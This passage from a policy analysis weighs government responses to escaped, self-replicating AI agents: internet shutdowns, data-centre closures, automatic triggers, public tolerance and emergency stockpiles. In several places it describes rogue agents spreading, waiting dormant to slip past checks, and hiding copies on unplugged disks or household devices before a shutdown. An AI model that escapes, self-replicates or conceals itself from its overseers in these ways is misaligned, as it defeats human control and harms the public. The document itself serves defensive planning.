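The growth model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that copying stops for D days while defenders remove copies at a rate d, and that the population afterwards grows at a net rate g. Compared with where it was when the shutdown began, the population gets back to its old size after

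D × (1 + d/g)

days. If a shutdown lasts 14 days, d is 0.15 and g is 0.10, 10,000 copies fall to about 1,220 and take another 21 days to recover. The shutdown has gained the defenders 35 days. At $8 billion to $10 billion a day, it would have cost the United States $112 billion to $140 billion.

The assumption about removal may be too optimistic. Defenders use the internet to find infected machines, send removal commands and deliver fixes, so d could fall sharply during a shutdown. Vermeer points out that people would also have to coordinate the eradication without the network. He suggests using AI tools against the agents first and shutting down the internet afterwards to limit their spread, which makes sense if the tools have to travel over the same network.

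Defenders could keep a few connections open to deliver fixes, much as Iran did for approved users, though agents might find a way to use them. Reconnecting slowly would also help. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) reports that Iran began restoring access gradually after its 88-day blackout. Governments could reconnect one area at a time, check for new activity, and cut that area off again if agents reappeared. But this check would miss a copy that waited a month before starting.

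The time gained helps only if defenders use it to repair enough machines that the population keeps shrinking. Otherwise, they will face the same decision a few weeks later, with a public that has already lived through one shutdown.

### Acting early on weak evidence

The least disruptive measures work best in the first days, when there may be little evidence of a serious threat. By the time everyone agrees that the threat is real, the agents may have spread too widely to be stopped by any measure that people would tolerate.

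A measure is worth taking if

p × w × H > C

where p is the chance that the threat is real, w is the chance that the measure stops it, H is the harm it would prevent and C is its cost. Suppose that closing one data centre for three days costs $15 million, has an even chance of stopping an escape and would prevent $10 billion of harm. The closure is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.3 per cent chance that the threat is real. Now suppose that the agents have spread, and a two-week global shutdown costs $450 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of working. Even if the threat is certain, the shutdown has to prevent more than $4.5 trillion of harm.

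These chances are invented, but they suggest that governments should be much quicker to close a data centre than they would probably want to be. But if they acted whenever the chance was 0.3 per cent, they would order more than 300 needless closures for each necessary one. Data-centre owners might then start fighting the orders in court or delaying their response. Pausing one suspicious program first would be far less disruptive and might be enough.

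The disruptions of November 2026, which apparently had ordinary technical causes, show the danger of taking drastic measures too quickly. If officials had acted on the suggestion that superintelligence was responsible by cutting networks, they would have made the disruptions to airlines and banks much worse.

Governments could save time by agreeing in advance on what would trigger each measure. Gruetzemacher compares this to stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors, which shut themselves down under unsafe conditions. He recommends automatic triggers mainly for accidents, where breaking a connection may end the problem, and prefers deliberate decisions when dealing with an AI that resists. He warns that automatic triggers are generally a poor choice for shutting down power or other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would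 be very damaging.

This division is sensible, but it leaves people to make the hardest decisions under pressure. Barnett and colleagues think governments may not take dangerous AI seriously enough until after an emergency. If so, the first government to face a rogue population might have no agreed triggers.

### What the public would accept

The advocacy group AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters online in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of these, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 per cent disagreed. Support was similar among Democrats and Republicans. But the question didn't cover how the switch would work or what using it might disrupt, and someone could easily want a switch at an AI company but object to losing their internet connection.

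Other polls have included a mild drawback in their questions. Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But slower development is much easier to accept than a week without card payments.

People's answers also depend on the alternatives they are offered. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57 per cent preferred banning local data centres to allowing them without AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. A shutdown might similarly lose support if people heard about a less drastic response, even one that was unlikely to work.

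Closing data centres would probably be the easiest measure to defend. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, while 21 per cent supported them. However, people who oppose a new data centre nearby might still be angry if the government closed an existing one and their bank stopped working as a result.

The closest evidence on how long people would tolerate a shutdown comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Many people accepted severe restrictions at first, but surveys in several countries found that they became less careful about keeping their distance from others as the months passed. They were more willing to keep wearing masks, which disrupted their lives less. In an Italian survey early in the pandemic, people were less willing to isolate if the lockdown lasted longer than they expected. A government fighting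 rogue agents would have trouble giving an honest end date, because it wouldn't know how many dormant copies were left.

The comparison with pandemic lockdowns probably overstates how patient people would be with an internet shutdown. During the pandemic they could see hospitals filling up, and the internet let many of them work, shop and talk to relatives from home. A shutdown would take that away. If it worked, people would also see less harm from the agents, and they might reasonably start to ask whether there had been a threat at all.

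Iran's shutdown lasted much longer than a democratic government could count on sustaining one. Kolahi warned that it was creating "lasting anger", and Business Standard's *Iran's internet shutdown crushing businesses in already battered economy* (2026) describes a public outcry that failed to change the rulers' minds. Iran's government had also killed thousands of demonstrators in the months before the war. The shutdown shows how long a harsh government can keep a country offline, but it is little evidence of how long people would agree to it. Some Iranians bypassed the shutdown despite very high prices, and in a rogue AI emergency such connections could help the agents too.

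Pollsters could get better evidence of whether people would tolerate a shutdown by describing different versions of the same emergency to randomly chosen groups. They could vary the length of the shutdown, the damage the agents had done and the chance that the shutdown would work. Even then, people might be less patient on the tenth day of a real shutdown than they had predicted in a survey.

### Backup food, medicine and power

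Gruetzemacher proposes making drastic measures less harmful before anyone needs them. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if people could still get food, medicine and emergency power during it. He also argues that an AI considering a takeover would have to take the threat of a shutdown more seriously, which might deter it. Smith and colleagues report that the players in RAND's exercise also prioritized resilient infrastructure.

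The first part of the argument is strong. Two weeks of basic food for 340 million Americans, at $3 a person a day, would cost about $14 billion. That is less than a national internet shutdown would cost over two days, at the rate estimated earlier. Storing, replacing and distributing the food would add to the cost. The food wouldn't prevent the shutdown's economic losses, but it could prevent hunger, which leaders would probably fear more. The supplies would also be useful after storms, wars and ordinary cyberattacks, even if no rogue population ever appeared.

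Little of this preparation seems to exist. Gruetzemacher reports that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their findings. He also doubts that government plans would work in a nationwide crisis. Medicine and power are harder to store than food. Many drugs expire or need refrigeration, and a hospital generator may have fuel for only a few days. Losing natural gas in winter could be especially dangerous in cold countries.

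Backup supplies also work better for short shutdowns than for long ones. They could help a country get through the 14 days in the earlier example, but they wouldn't give defenders a new way to find a dormant copy. If eradication required keeping networks off for months, two weeks of stockpiles would only delay when leaders had to turn the networks back on.

The argument about deterrence is weaker. It assumes an AI that plans far ahead and cares about the risk of failure. A swarm of simple agents that keep copying themselves probably wouldn't weigh that risk. A more capable agent might respond to the threat by hiding copies on unplugged disks or household devices before doing anything that could provoke a shutdown.

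Making shutdowns easier to survive could also make them more tempting. Governments already cut off the internet for other reasons, and Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) links the rise in shutdowns in 2025 to efforts to suppress dissent. A ruler with stockpiles and a plan for disconnecting the country could claim that rogue agents had spread and use the plan against protesters. Building a national switch for the internet adds far more to this risk than stockpiling food and medicine does. Governments could start with the supplies, and require independent confirmation of the threat and a fixed expiry date before anyone could use the switch.
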